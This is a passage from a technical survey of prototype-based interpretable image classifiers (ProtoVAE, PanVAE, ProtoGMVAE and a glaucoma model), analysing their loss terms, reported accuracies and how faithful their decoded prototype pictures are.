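For a code $z$ of ten numbers, 12 coefficients determine each class's score: one on $\|z\|^2$, ten on the entries of $z$, and a constant. The shallow network has 15 weights per class, and for almost any 15 prototypes these weights can produce every combination of the 12 coefficients. Random prototypes therefore allow every class boundary that learned ones do, and the encoder can learn to place the digits on the correct sides.

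The sharp pictures probably come from the $R_1$ term, assuming it stayed in the loss. This term normally pulls a prototype towards the nearest training code. When the prototype can't move, the term can fall only if the encoder moves codes towards the prototype, and the decoder then learns to draw digits from that neighbourhood. A sharp picture is therefore no evidence that training moved the prototype to a good place, since training can also arrange the digits around an arbitrary point.

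In the model with copied prototypes, one of the 15 prototypes looks like an 8 or a 9, but its assigned class is 0. A reviewer noticed this mismatch in the printed weights, and the published article mentions it, though the July preprint did not. The example is hard to interpret because 15 weights for 12 quantities leave three spare dimensions. Changing the weights along these dimensions doesn't change any score for any image, so many different weight tables describe the same classifier. A large enough change would give the prototype a different assigned class.

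### Zeros against all other digits

The third experiment avoids this ambiguity, because four prototypes in ten dimensions leave no spare weights unless the prototypes are in a special position. García-Cuesta and colleagues trained a network to separate "0" from "others", using all the zeros in the MNIST training set and an equal number of other digits. They used 80 per cent of these images for training and split the rest equally between validation and testing. The network again had four layers, with 20, 15, 15 and 4 prototypes.

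The model reached 99.48 per cent accuracy on the test images, with an NNE of 0.14, and two of its four final prototypes decoded to shapeless clouds. García-Cuesta and colleagues then copied the four prototypes into a shallow network, froze them and trained the rest, and they report 99.83 per cent accuracy for this network. MNIST has just under 6,000 training images of a zero, so the test portion holds about 1,200 images, and the difference in accuracy between the two models is about four images.

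In the shallow model, the fourth prototype decodes to a clear 0, but the softmax of its reversed weights gives "others" a share of 66 per cent. García-Cuesta and colleagues looked up the 12 test images whose codes are closest to this prototype. All 12 are well-formed zeros, and the network classifies them all correctly.

### What 66 per cent means

The 66 per cent is not the probability that an image near the prototype counts as "others", as the 12 zeros already show. It is another way of writing the difference between two weights. With two classes, the ratio of the shares is

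$$\frac{0.66}{0.34} = e^{\,W_{0} - W_{\text{others}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W_0 - W_{\text{others}} = \ln\frac{0.66}{0.34} \approx 0.66.$$

Each unit of squared distance from the prototype raises the score of "0" by 0.66 points relative to "others". (It is a coincidence that 0.66 appears twice.) This is backwards for a prototype that looks like a 0, because the images farthest from it get the strongest push towards "0".

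The prediction depends on the sum over all four prototypes, so the other three can outweigh this effect. Distances are never negative, and the published formula has no constant term. If distance from every prototype raised the score of "0", the network would classify every image as a zero. Distance from at least one prototype must therefore lower that score, which fits the published article's statement that the second prototype's assigned class is 0. In the following example, 0.66 is the reported value and all the other numbers are invented. Positive points favour "0".

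| Prototype | Points per unit of distance | Distance of a 0 | Points | Distance of a 7 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1.00 | 0.5 | −0.50 | 4.0 | −4.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| Total | | | 3.07 | | −1.91 |

The zero lies almost on the fourth prototype but still gets a probability of 96 per cent for "0", because it is close to prototype 2 and far from prototypes 1 and 3. The 7 gets 87 per cent for "others" because it is far from prototype 2. Deleting the fourth prototype would hardly affect the zero and would move the 7's score from −1.91 to −2.90, further towards the correct class, "others".

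García-Cuesta and colleagues conclude that the prototype could act as a decoy. It could for anyone who sees only the picture, because they would expect closeness to the prototype to favour "0", when it favours "others". The paper also concludes that the decisive signal for "others" is "anchored in a visually canonical zero", but this doesn't follow from the published numbers. If the prototype lies among the zeros, most other digits are far from it, and that distance counts against "others". The network must therefore classify a 7 as "others" through the remaining prototypes, despite this one.

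A weight can also have the wrong sign even if the model doesn't treat zeros oddly. If prototypes 2 and 4 are close to each other, an image far from one is also far from the other, so their effects largely cancel, and the weights −1.00 and 0.66 together act much like a single weight of −0.34. The rest of their combined effect comes from the small difference between the two distances. By the algebra above, that difference depends on the direction of the image's code from the pair, not on how closely it resembles either prototype. The published article doesn't give the distances between the four prototypes, so one can't tell whether this happened here.

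The picture is good evidence of where the prototype lies in latent space, since the prototype decodes to a 0 and the 12 nearest test images are zeros. But the picture isn't faithful to the prototype's contribution, because it suggests that the prototype counts for the class of zeros when it counts for the other class.

### How far the result reaches

García-Cuesta and colleagues present one such prototype in detail, from a model whose four prototypes they froze before training the rest. In the published version, they call this case representative of others they examined but give no count, so the rate of such mismatches is unknown. All the experiments use MNIST. One reviewer objected that MNIST is too simple to support claims about a structural paradox, and that nobody could reproduce the results without the code. The researchers had called the paradox "inherent to the architecture itself"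 in the preprint, but they call it only potentially inherent in the published abstract.

It is also unclear which network was used, because the text attributes the 66 per cent to the shallow network, but the printed weight matrix is captioned as the deep network's. If the picture and the weights came from different networks, the comparison between them would be invalid, though the algebra would still hold. The experiment is good evidence that a clear mismatch can occur alongside nearly perfect accuracy, but it doesn't show how common such mismatches are.

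### Showing the weights or fixing the class

A defender of rendered prototypes can answer that nobody should show the picture alone. Li and colleagues printed the weights next to the pictures, and a caption such as "looks like a 0, closeness favours others" would keep the picture from misleading readers. Such captions are easy to add when there are only four prototypes.

When a model has hundreds of prototypes, a shortened list can mislead, because two images can share the same list and get different predictions. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) calculated how many of the most active prototypes one must know to be certain of the prediction. They studied ProtoPNet models, which have no decoder. The average was 8.8 prototypes on MNIST, 41 on CIFAR-10 and 239 on a set of bird photographs, whereas a typical explanation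 shows ten.

Large weights cause a related problem. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) describes a photograph of a fish crow that PIPNet, another prototype classifier, labels a raven. The prototype most similar to the photograph, a patch of feathers, correctly indicates a crow, but a less similar prototype, a hooked beak, has a higher weight and decides the result. A viewer would need both the similarities and the weights to see this.

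The other reply is to fix each prototype's class before training. If a prototype has a weight of −1 for the class "0" and a weight of 0 for "others", closeness to it can only favour "0", so the wrong sign in the third experiment cannot occur. A reviewer proposed testing whether such constraints remove the mismatches without lowering accuracy. García-Cuesta and colleagues leave training constraints and later audits to future work as possible safeguards.

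How much accuracy is lost depends on the constraint. Saralajew and colleagues built a final layer in which each class divides a total weight of one between evidence from the prototypes' presence and evidence from their absence. It scored 87.8 per cent on the bird photographs. When they allowed only evidence from presence, accuracy fell to 28.6 per cent. However, their prototypes had no fixed classes, and ProtoPNet, whose prototypes start with fixed classes, still classifies birds well.

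Fixing a prototype's class determines which class it counts towards, but not what its image looks like. Because $R_1$ ignores labels, a prototype with the fixed class "others" could still end up among the zeros if the remaining prototypes compensated for it. Restricting the minimum in $R_1$ to images of the prototype's own class would mostly prevent this. ProtoPNet's projection similarly searches only within the prototype's class. Even then, images that are close in latent space may not look alike to a person. *Birds look like cars* (2025) presents a classifier that identifies bird species with 85 per cent accuracy by comparing them with prototypes of cars.

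## ProtoVAE: class prototypes in a variational autoencoder

Gautam and colleagues presented ProtoVAE at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2022. Every prototype has a class label from the start, and a term of the loss pulls the prototype and the images of its class together during training. The networks of Li and colleagues and of García-Cuesta and colleagues have no term that ties a prototype's position to a class, so a prototype can lie among images of zeros and still count as evidence against a zero.

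Gautam and colleagues wanted to train the encoder, decoder, prototypes and classifier all at once. They rejected ProtoPNet's projection because it interrupts training and, in their view, lowers accuracy. Without projection, however, a prototype can end up far from every training code, where the decoder may turn it into a poor image. Li and colleagues had addressed this with the penalty $R_1$. Gautam and colleagues replaced the plain autoencoder with a variational one, arguing that VAEs reconstruct unfamiliar inputs better. That argument concerns unfamiliar images, but the problem here is unfamiliar codes. The stronger reason is that a VAE's decoder trains on random draws from around each image's mean code, and ProtoVAE's prior pulls those means towards the prototypes.

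### Three requirements

Gautam and colleagues set out three properties that a self-explainable model should have. It is transparent if it classifies using its concepts (here the prototypes) without the help of a complex black-box model, and if those concepts are "visualizable in input space", meaning people can view them as images. It is diverse if its concepts represent non-overlapping information in the latent space. It is trustworthy if it performs as well as its closest black-box counterpart, and if its explanations are similar for similar images and represent the real contribution of the input features to the prediction.

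Any decoder satisfies the viewing condition, because it returns an image for any point in latent space. Even a decoder that returned the same grey square for every prototype would satisfy it. The other condition for transparency can apply only to the steps after the encoder, because the encoder is a deep network that nobody can interpret. Gautam and colleagues compare six models and credit only ProtoVAE with all three properties, but its transparency rating follows from its design, not from a measurement.

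Some of the same researchers later made this criticism of the whole field in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that transparency "is assumed based on architectural choices" and that researchers at best confirm it by looking at the prototypes. They proposed measuring the share of prototypes that are not the most similar prototype to any training image. For a ProtoVAE with a larger encoder, this share was zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but 56 per cent on a set of sketches and 64 per cent on STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. These prototypes may still influence the classification, because their similarities enter the class scores. But a viewer would probably take their pictures for typical members of their class, even though every training image is more similar to another prototype.

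### From image to class score

As in any VAE, the decoder reconstructs the image from a code $z$ drawn at random around the encoder's mean $\mu$. The classifier compares the same $z$ with every prototype using ProtoPNet's logarithmic similarity, and a linear layer turns the similarities into class scores.

Gautam and colleagues tested the model on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a ten-class subset of QuickDraw (sketches). Each code has 256 numbers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 512 for the other three datasets. Each class has five prototypes on MNIST and SVHN and ten on the others, so the MNIST model has 50 prototypes and 500 class weights.

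The loss is a plain sum of three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + L_{\text{orth}} + L_{\text{VAE}}$$

$L_{\text{pred}}$ is the usual cross-entropy between the predicted probabilities and the correct class. Gautam and colleagues argue that this loss also keeps the prototypes of different classes apart, because a linear classifier can succeed only if the encoder separates the classes.

The linear classifier receives the 50 similarities but not the prototypes' labels, so nothing forces the weight between a prototype of "3" and the class "3" to be positive. Suppose two prototypes of "3" lie close together and an image of a 3 has a similarity of 2 to each. With weights of 3 and −1, they add $6 - 2 = 4$ points to class "3". The prediction is correct, even though similarity to the second prototype lowers the score of that prototype's own class. ProtoPNet makes this less likely by starting with fixed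 weights that follow the labels. In ProtoVAE, the labels act only through the other two parts of the loss, which determine where the prototypes lie. Gautam and colleagues don't report the learned weights, so readers can't check how often they conflict with the labels.

### Keeping the prototypes of a class apart

If all five prototypes of a class moved to its centre, four of them would be redundant. The second part of the loss is there to prevent this. Let $M$ be the number of prototypes per class, and let $\bar\Phi_k$ be the matrix whose $M$ columns are the prototypes of class $k$ minus their mean. Then

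$$L_{\text{orth}} = \sum_k \left\| \bar\Phi_k^\top \bar\Phi_k - I_M \right\|_F^2$$

where $I_M$ is the identity matrix and the squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of $\bar\Phi_k^\top \bar\Phi_k$ is the inner product of two centred prototypes. The term would be zero if the centred prototypes were orthonormal, meaning that each had length 1 and every two stood at right angles.

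Centred prototypes can never be exactly orthonormal. With two prototypes this is easy to see, because once their mean is subtracted they point in opposite directions. In general, the centred prototypes add up to the zero vector, whereas $M$ orthonormal vectors add up to a vector of squared length $M$. The matrix $\bar\Phi_k^\top \bar\Phi_k$ therefore has an eigenvalue of 0 for the vector of ones, where the identity has 1, and every class contributes at least 1 to the loss. It reaches this minimum when

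$$\bar\Phi_k^\top \bar\Phi_k = I_M - \tfrac{1}{M}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

With five prototypes, each then has a squared distance of 0.8 from the class mean. Any two centred prototypes have an inner product of −0.2, so the angle between them is about 104 degrees and their squared distance is $0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 2$. The prototypes therefore form the corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of an equilateral triangle.

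The term can't reach zero, which does no harm in training because a constant in the loss doesn't change which way the prototypes move. But the term pushes the prototypes in every class towards the same spacing, however varied the images in that class are. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that every class gets the same number of prototypes even though handwritten 4s vary more than 1s. Equal spacing in latent space also doesn't guarantee pictures that look different, because the decoder may produce similar images from two separate points.

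### The weighted KL term

The third part of the loss contains the reconstruction error and the KL divergence. With several prototypes per class, the model needs a rule for how strongly each one should attract an image. Gautam and colleagues treat the prototypes as the centres of a mixture of VAEs that share one network. For an image of class $k$, with similarity $s_j$ to the $j$-th prototype $\phi_{kj}$ of that class, the loss is

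$$\|x - g(z)\|^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{s_j}{\sum_l s_l}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu, \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(\phi_{kj}, I)\big).$$

Prototypes of other classes don't appear in the sum. If every standard deviation is 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance from $\mu$ to the prototype.

Suppose a class has two prototypes, and an image is at squared distances of 1 and 4 from them. Ignoring the noise in $z$, the similarities are about 0.69 and 0.22, so the weights are 0.76 and 0.24. The KL terms are 0.5 and 2, and their weighted sum is 0.38 + 0.49 = 0.87.

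In *ProtoGMVAE*, Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026) object to this product. When an image resembles a prototype, the similarity is high and the KL divergence is low, so multiplying them "can have a contradictory effect". The example partly supports their objection, because the prototype that the image resembles less contributes more to the loss despite its lower weight.

A prototype's pull on the image's mean code differs from its contribution to the loss. With the weights held fixed, the pull equals the prototype's weight times its distance from the code, which gives 0.76 for the closer prototype and 0.49 for the farther one. With equal weights, the pulls would be 0.5 and 1, so the farther prototype would pull harder. The weighting therefore lets each image settle near the prototype it already resembles, as a mixture should here.

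The weights also change as the image moves, and this is where the two factors work against each other. Keep the first prototype at a squared distance of 1 and move the second away:

| Squared distance of the second prototype | Loss with equal weights | Loss with similarity weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 2.50 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 25.25 | 1.20 |

With similarity weights, the loss keeps rising as the divergence grows but never exceeds 1.22, because the falling similarity almost cancels the increase. The image and the second prototype still attract each other, but more and more weakly, so a prototype that strays far from its class would barely be pulled back. The orthonormality term reduces this risk by keeping the prototypes of a class close together.

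The noise also matters, because the squared distance from a prototype to a draw $z$ is larger on average than the squared distance to $\mu$, by the sum of the variances. If all 256 standard deviations were 1, the squared distances in the example would become about 257 and 260, and the weights 50.3 and 49.7 per cent, so the similarity weighting would have almost no effect. How much the objection matters in practice depends on how small the standard deviations become in training, which the ProtoVAE paper doesn't report. Blanchard and colleagues did not test the weighting on its own either, but they measured ProtoVAE's coverage of the data by its prototypes and found it poor.

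### Accuracy against the black box

For the requirement on performance, Gautam and colleagues trained a black-box network with the same encoder, followed directly by a linear classifier. They also trained three other self-explainable models on that encoder: ProtoPNet; SENN, the 2018 design by Melis and Jaakkola; and FLINT, which trains an interpreter network alongside a predictor. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly, averaged over four runs:

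| Dataset | Black box | ProtoVAE | FLINT | SENN | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 94.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5 | 91.9 | 91.5 | 88.3 | 85.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 67.8 |
| QuickDraw | 86.7 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 79.3 | 58.7 |
| SVHN | 92.3 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 91.5 | 88.6 |

ProtoVAE is slightly more accurate than the black box on four datasets and matches it on SVHN, where the 0.1-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Gautam and colleagues write that ProtoVAE beats the black box on all five, but the SVHN figures don't support this. Blanchard and colleagues ran the public code with its default settings and report the same accuracies on the four datasets they used. The ProtoPNet column is less reliable because the model scored much higher in later tests.

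Whether ProtoVAE matches the black box depends on the encoder. With ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.5 per cent, lower than with the small encoder. In 2023, Gautam and colleagues repeated the comparison with the 34-layer version. ProtoVAE scored 83.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 against 85.6 for the black box, and 85.6 against 91.8 on STL-10. It was also behind on QuickDraw, but level or ahead on the other four datasets. ProtoVAE therefore meets the researchers' own definition of trustworthy performance only with some encoders and datasets.

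### What changes the pictures

Gautam and colleagues removed parts of the loss and retrained the model on MNIST:

| Loss | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Full loss | 99.4 |
| Without orthonormality | 99.2 |
| Without the KL term | 58.8 |
| Without both | 98.9 |

Without orthonormality, the prototypes of each class collapsed to the centre of that class. Without the KL term, the prototype images became unreliable, and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10.7 points.

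In the last row of the table, the classifier reaches 98.9 per cent with neither the KL term nor orthonormality, so it doesn't need the KL term as such. The lower accuracy in the third row comes from using orthonormality alone. A likely explanation is that orthonormality fixes the distances between prototypes, while without the KL term nothing brings the codes to the same scale. With neither term, the prototypes can move to wherever the codes are. The researchers don't discuss this case or show pictures for it. Pictures could have shown whether an accurate classifier of this kind can have unrecognizable prototypes.

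The weight given to the reconstruction error also affects the decoded prototypes. On QuickDraw, Gautam and colleagues trained models with weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and the prototypes became sharper with each increase. At 100, the cats had clear outlines and whiskers. They suggest a higher weight for safety-critical uses such as healthcare, where users need clearer explanations. In their example on SVHN, a ResNet-18 model reached 91.2 per cent accuracy with a weight of 10, compared with 92.2 per cent with the ordinary weight.

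A higher weight forces the encoder to keep more detail, so the sharper picture may well be a better record of the code. But the encoder keeps the added detail because the decoder needs it, so whiskers in the picture don't show that the classifier uses them.

More prototypes per class also gave sharper pictures. With three per class on CIFAR-10, Gautam and colleagues found the automobile prototypes hard to recognize as cars, while with 20 per class the prototypes showed cars from several directions. This fits the view that a blurry prototype is an average, since each prototype represents fewer images when there are 20.

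The researchers interpret two other features of the pictures as signs of what is important for classification, but both interpretations are doubtful. House-number photographs often contain neighbouring digits, yet the decoded SVHN prototypes show only the digit of their class, and the supplement calls them "more faithful" for that reason. In the CelebA face prototypes, the background is blurry while hair and skin colour are clear, and the paper describes the blurred features as less important. Neighbouring digits and backgrounds vary from photograph to photograph, so averaging would blur them whether or not the classifier used them, as with the car colours in Li and colleagues' work.

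The CelebA model distinguishes men from women with 20 prototypes for each, and it classifies 98.2 per cent of the test images correctly. When Gautam and colleagues examined its latent space, they found one prototype labelled "male" among the codes of women. They suggest that it may help with long-haired men, whom no other male prototype represents. That is possible, but the classifier has no access to the prototype's label, so closeness to this prototype could count towards either class, and the classifier's weights would show which.

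### The relevance maps and their tests

Besides decoded pictures, ProtoVAE provides relevance maps as explanations. Each map marks the pixels that account for the similarity between a test image and a prototype. Gautam and colleagues compute the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from a number inside the network and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among its inputs according to their contributions.

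The starting point differs from the similarity that the classifier uses. For each latent dimension $i$, it is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{(\mu_i - \phi_i)^2 + \eta}$$

with a small positive constant $\eta$. This is large wherever the image and the prototype agree closely in that dimension. Suppose the squared differences in two dimensions are 0.01 and 1. The starting values are then about 100 and 1, so nearly all the relevance comes from the first dimension. The classifier adds the squared differences before it takes the logarithm. Its similarity is therefore 0.69, and the second dimension is what keeps it from being higher. A map of this kind shows where an image agrees with a prototype. It doesn't show which differences lower the score, and it leaves out the class weights.

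Some of the maps make intuitive sense. In a sketch of a dog, the legs match an ant prototype, the face matches an apple prototype and the ears match a cat prototype. For several CIFAR-10 images, the maps show which part of an aircraft or ship the model matches to a prototype from another class. Gautam and colleagues recommend using the maps as extra information when the decoded prototypes are too blurry to help.

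The ProtoVAE paper tests the maps by removing the half of the pixels that a map ranks as least relevant and recomputing the similarity to the prototype. If the map is right, the similarity should hardly fall. On MNIST it fell by an average of 0.4 per cent for ProtoVAE and 3.4 per cent for ProtoPNet, and on CIFAR-10 by 6.6 and 11.6 per cent. The similarity rose in 70 per cent of cases for ProtoVAE on CIFAR-10, and in 50 per cent for ProtoPNet.

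This test uses the classifier's own similarity, so it helps justify the different starting point. But if a model's similarities barely react to any change in the image, the drop will be small even when the map is random, and the published comparison includes no random maps.

The relevance-ordering test compares ProtoVAE with ProtoPNet. Gautam and colleagues started from an image of random pixels, inserted the real image's pixels from most to least relevant, and recorded how quickly the probability of the predicted class rose. They used 100 test images each from MNIST, QuickDraw and SVHN. The probability curve was higher for ProtoVAE than for ProtoPNet on all three datasets. On MNIST, ProtoPNet did worse when its own relevance maps set the order than when the order was random.

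A year later, the ranking on MNIST reversed. Gautam and colleagues ran a reversed version of the test, replacing the least relevant pixels with noise first, on models with the 34-layer encoder. With a good map, the probability should stay high for a long time as pixels are replaced, which gives a large area under the curve. On MNIST the area was 0.20 for ProtoVAE and 0.57 for ProtoPNet, and this time ProtoVAE was the one that stayed below its random baseline. On CelebA, ProtoVAE had the best result, at 0.83. The 2022 result clearly doesn't hold for ProtoVAE in general, but the two studies differ in encoder, order of replacement and propagation rules, so one can't say which change reversed the ranking.

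Neither kind of test checks the requirement that similar images have similar explanations. Testing it would mean changing an image slightly and comparing the two maps.

The decoder plays no part in these calculations, so the numerical tests all concern the maps, and none of them tests the decoded pictures.

Gautam and colleagues support the pictures with a visual comparison. For one class from each of four datasets, they placed a decoded prototype beside the three training images closest to it in latent space. A 4 with an extended bar appears next to similar 4s, a left-facing banana next to other left-facing bananas, and a white dog on a dark background next to similar dogs. The paper presents this as proof that a prototype is the "real mean" of part of its class. The comparison is reasonable evidence that these four pictures resemble the training images near them in latent space, but four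 chosen examples are too few to establish how often this happens. Gautam and colleagues also don't report round-trip errors, which they could have calculated by encoding the pictures again.

### A glaucoma classifier that compares pictures

In *Prototype-based Interpretable Model for Glaucoma Detection* (2024), Singh, Vivek and colleagues made the decoded picture part of the classifier. Glaucoma is an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. Doctors look for signs of it in photographs of the retina, and one of the main signs is a large optic cup, the hollow at the centre of the optic disc.

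Singh and colleagues first train a VAE on retinal photographs, with two added losses that penalise blur. Its decoder takes a class label as well as a code, so it learns to draw either a healthy retina or one with glaucoma. They then freeze the decoder and discard the VAE's encoder. A prototype is a learned code for this decoder. To classify a photograph, the model decodes each prototype into a picture and passes both the photograph and the picture through the same feature extractor, which can come from any standard image classifier. It compares the two sets of features with the logarithmic similarity, and a linear layer produces the class scores. (For several prototypes per class, they borrow ProtoVAE's orthonormality term and divide by $M$ when they take the mean, a step missing from the formula in the ProtoVAE paper.)

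Here the classifier can't run without the prototypes' pictures, which in ProtoVAE are a by-product. Two prototypes with identical pictures have identical features, so the model cannot use a part of the code that the decoder ignores. This removes the problem that the round-trip error was meant to detect. The feature extractor may still pick up something in the picture that a viewer overlooks, and the linear weights are still learned.

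The class label given to the decoder is also the main reason the prototypes look like clear digits, and the classifier is about as accurate without that clarity. Singh and colleagues tested the model on MNIST with and without the label. With it, each prototype looks like its own digit and accuracy is 99.17 per cent. Without it, some prototypes mix 2 with 3, 7 with 9, or 3 with 5 and 8, but accuracy is still 99.13 per cent, a difference of four images in 10,000.

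For glaucoma, they used a public set of 485 retinal photographs and kept 146 for testing. They measured accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (a summary of the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms) and sensitivity (the share of glaucoma cases the model finds). With VGG16 as the feature extractor, the prototype model reached 95.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 95.9 for the ordinary classifier, a difference of one photograph. Its sensitivity was 98.1 per cent, compared with 92.3. The test set appears to contain 52 glaucoma images, so the prototype model found three more of them than the ordinary classifier did.

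The best ProtoVAE in the comparison reached 93.2 per cent accuracy, but it used images of 64 by 64 pixels, while the new model used 224 by 224. Singh and colleagues describe ProtoVAE's decoded retinas as "extremely blurry" at every code size they tried. They attribute the blur to the difficulty of training one network for reconstruction, the KL term and classification together.

Singh and colleagues' own prototypes show a larger optic cup and more strongly curved blood vessels for glaucoma than for healthy eyes. One version has good accuracy but visible artefacts around the vessels. The researchers judged the prototypes by eye and report no ratings by eye doctors. They also didn't test whether the classifier responds to cup size, for example by enlarging the cup in a photograph of a healthy eye and checking whether the glaucoma score rises. Because the decoder learned from labelled photographs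 how the two classes look, it would tend to draw a larger cup for glaucoma even if the classifier relied on something else.

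## PanVAE and ProtoGMVAE: making prototypes cover the data

ProtoVAE's orthonormality term pushes the prototypes of each class towards a spacing of about 1.4 units. That is very close in a latent space of 256 dimensions, where a typical draw from the unit-variance Gaussian around a prototype lies 16 units from the centre. Even someone who knew two such Gaussians exactly, with centres 1.4 units apart, could tell which one had produced a given draw only 76 per cent of the time.

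Kjærsgaard, Boubekki and Clemmensen (2024), in *Pantypes*, pointed out that prototypes can satisfy the orthonormality term while occupying a small part of the latent space, which leaves rarer kinds of image without a prototype. When they multiplied the term by 100 on Fashion-MNIST, the decoded prototypes hardly changed. This follows from the formula, because a stronger penalty only enforces the same spacing more strictly. They wanted better coverage, meaning prototypes that together represent the variety of the training data.

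### PanVAE's volume term

Their model, PanVAE, keeps ProtoVAE's network, cross-entropy and VAE loss, but replaces the orthonormality term with

$$L_{\text{vol}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\det(\Phi_k^\top \Phi_k)}}$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and the columns of $\Phi_k$ are the prototypes of class $k$. The square root is the volume of the parallelotope, a slanted box, whose edges run from the origin to the prototypes. The idea comes from determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour subsets with dissimilar members.

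With two prototypes $a$ and $b$, the box is a parallelogram:

$$\sqrt{\det(\Phi^\top\Phi)} = \sqrt{\|a\|^2\|b\|^2 - (a\cdot b)^2} = \|a\|\,\|b\|\sin\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Two prototypes of length 1 at right angles span an area of 1, so the loss is 1. At 30 degrees the area is 0.5 and the loss is 2, and as the two directions merge the loss grows without limit. Doubling both lengths quadruples the area. The term therefore has no preferred spacing and always rewards more volume, while the KL term pulls the prototypes back towards the images of their class. A higher weight on the volume term moves the balance outwards. When Kjærsgaard and colleagues raised that weight by a factor of 100, the decoded shoes and bags did become more varied.

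The volume also depends on where the origin is. The prototypes $(10, 0)$ and $(10, 1)$ are 1 unit apart but span an area of 10, while $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are 1.4 units apart and span an area of 1. Moving all of a class's prototypes away from the origin can therefore lower the loss without spreading them out. Subtracting the class mean, as ProtoVAE does, wouldn't solve this, because the centred prototypes add up to zero and so the volume they span is always zero. The term rules out a complete collapse, but only experiments can show whether it improves coverage.

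### Evidence that PanVAE covers more

On MNIST, PanVAE's prototypes for the digit 1 include a left-leaning stroke, a right-leaning stroke and a 1 with a horizontal base. PanVAE is about as accurate as ProtoVAE. Kjærsgaard and colleagues report 92.2 per cent for PanVAE and 91.6 per cent for ProtoVAE on Fashion-MNIST, and differences of at most 0.1 percentage points on MNIST, QuickDraw and CelebA.

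They also measured coverage, which earlier papers had mostly judged by eye. Their first measure is the Davies–Bouldin index. It assigns each image to its most similar prototype and computes $s_i$, the average distance from prototype $i$ to its images. For every pair of prototypes it then takes

$$R_{ij} = \frac{s_i + s_j}{d_{ij}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two. The index is the average, over all prototypes, of the largest $R_{ij}$, so a low value means compact groups that lie far apart. PanVAE had the lower value on all four datasets, for example 1.09 against 1.35 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.82 against 2.57 on QuickDraw. The volume term tends to increase $d_{ij}$ directly, so some improvement was to be expected.

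For the second measure, they took the 100 images closest to each prototype and drew the convex hull around them, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. In a two-dimensional map of the "bag" class in Fashion-MNIST, PanVAE's hull covered 77 per cent of the area of the whole class, compared with 33 per cent for ProtoVAE's. This result is for a single class, and the mapping method, UMAP, distorts distances when it flattens 256 dimensions into two. A hull also includes any gaps between the images. If the images form four groups at the corners of a square, the hull covers the whole square, even if most of the class sits in the middle with no prototype nearby.

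Better coverage may also affect who gets correct predictions. Kjærsgaard and colleagues trained both models on UTK Face, which contains photographs of about 20,000 people, 23 per cent of them white men and 9 per cent Black women. With PanVAE, accuracy rose from 91.7 to 94.9 per cent for Black women and fell from 96.4 to 95.2 per cent for white men. They warn that rewarding volume encourages visual variety of any kind. If background and pose vary more than skin tone, the prototypes may spread over backgrounds and poses, so the researchers used cropped and aligned faces.

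### Prototypes pushed outside the data

A strong volume term can push a prototype past the edge of its class. Kjærsgaard and colleagues treat this as a way to choose the number of prototypes. The model starts with more than it needs, and the term pushes surplus prototypes out of simple classes. After training, the user deletes each prototype that isn't the most similar one to any training image. In their MNIST model, one of the prototypes for 9 met this criterion. Gautam and colleagues applied the same criterion to ProtoVAE's prototypes.

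Deleting a distant prototype usually does little harm. At a squared distance of 100 its similarity is only 0.01, so it adds almost nothing to a class score unless its weight is very large. But the rule doesn't take distance into account, so it would also delete a prototype that ranks second for thousands of images, although that prototype may add substantially to their scores. The paper doesn't compare accuracy before and after pruning.

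Blanchard and colleagues call the pruning a workaround for a side effect of the volume term. In their PanVAE model of Fashion-MNIST with 100 prototypes, some prototypes were at the borders of the clusters and represented very few images. Many others stayed in the middle, probably because the ones at the borders already made the volume large. More prototypes therefore added little variety.

### ProtoGMVAE's mixture of Gaussians

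Blanchard and colleagues presented their model, ProtoGMVAE, at the WACV computer-vision conference in March 2026. Its loss has no diversity term. They argue that prototypes crowd together because the models describe the distribution of codes badly, and that prototypes will cover the data if they are the components of a Gaussian mixture fitted to that distribution.

The model generates images in three steps, following *Variational Deep Embedding* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2016), which clustered images without labels. First, it picks a component $y$ from $m$ components, each with probability $1/m$. Next, it draws a code $z$ from that component's Gaussian, which has mean $\hat\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\hat\sigma_j$ if $y = j$. Finally, it decodes $z$ into an image.

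The encoder works in the other direction and has two branches. One branch takes the image $x$ and returns $m$ probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_m$, which estimate how likely each component is to have produced it. The other takes the image and a component $j$ and returns a mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviations $\sigma_j$ for the image's code under that component. With squared error for the reconstruction, the loss for one image is

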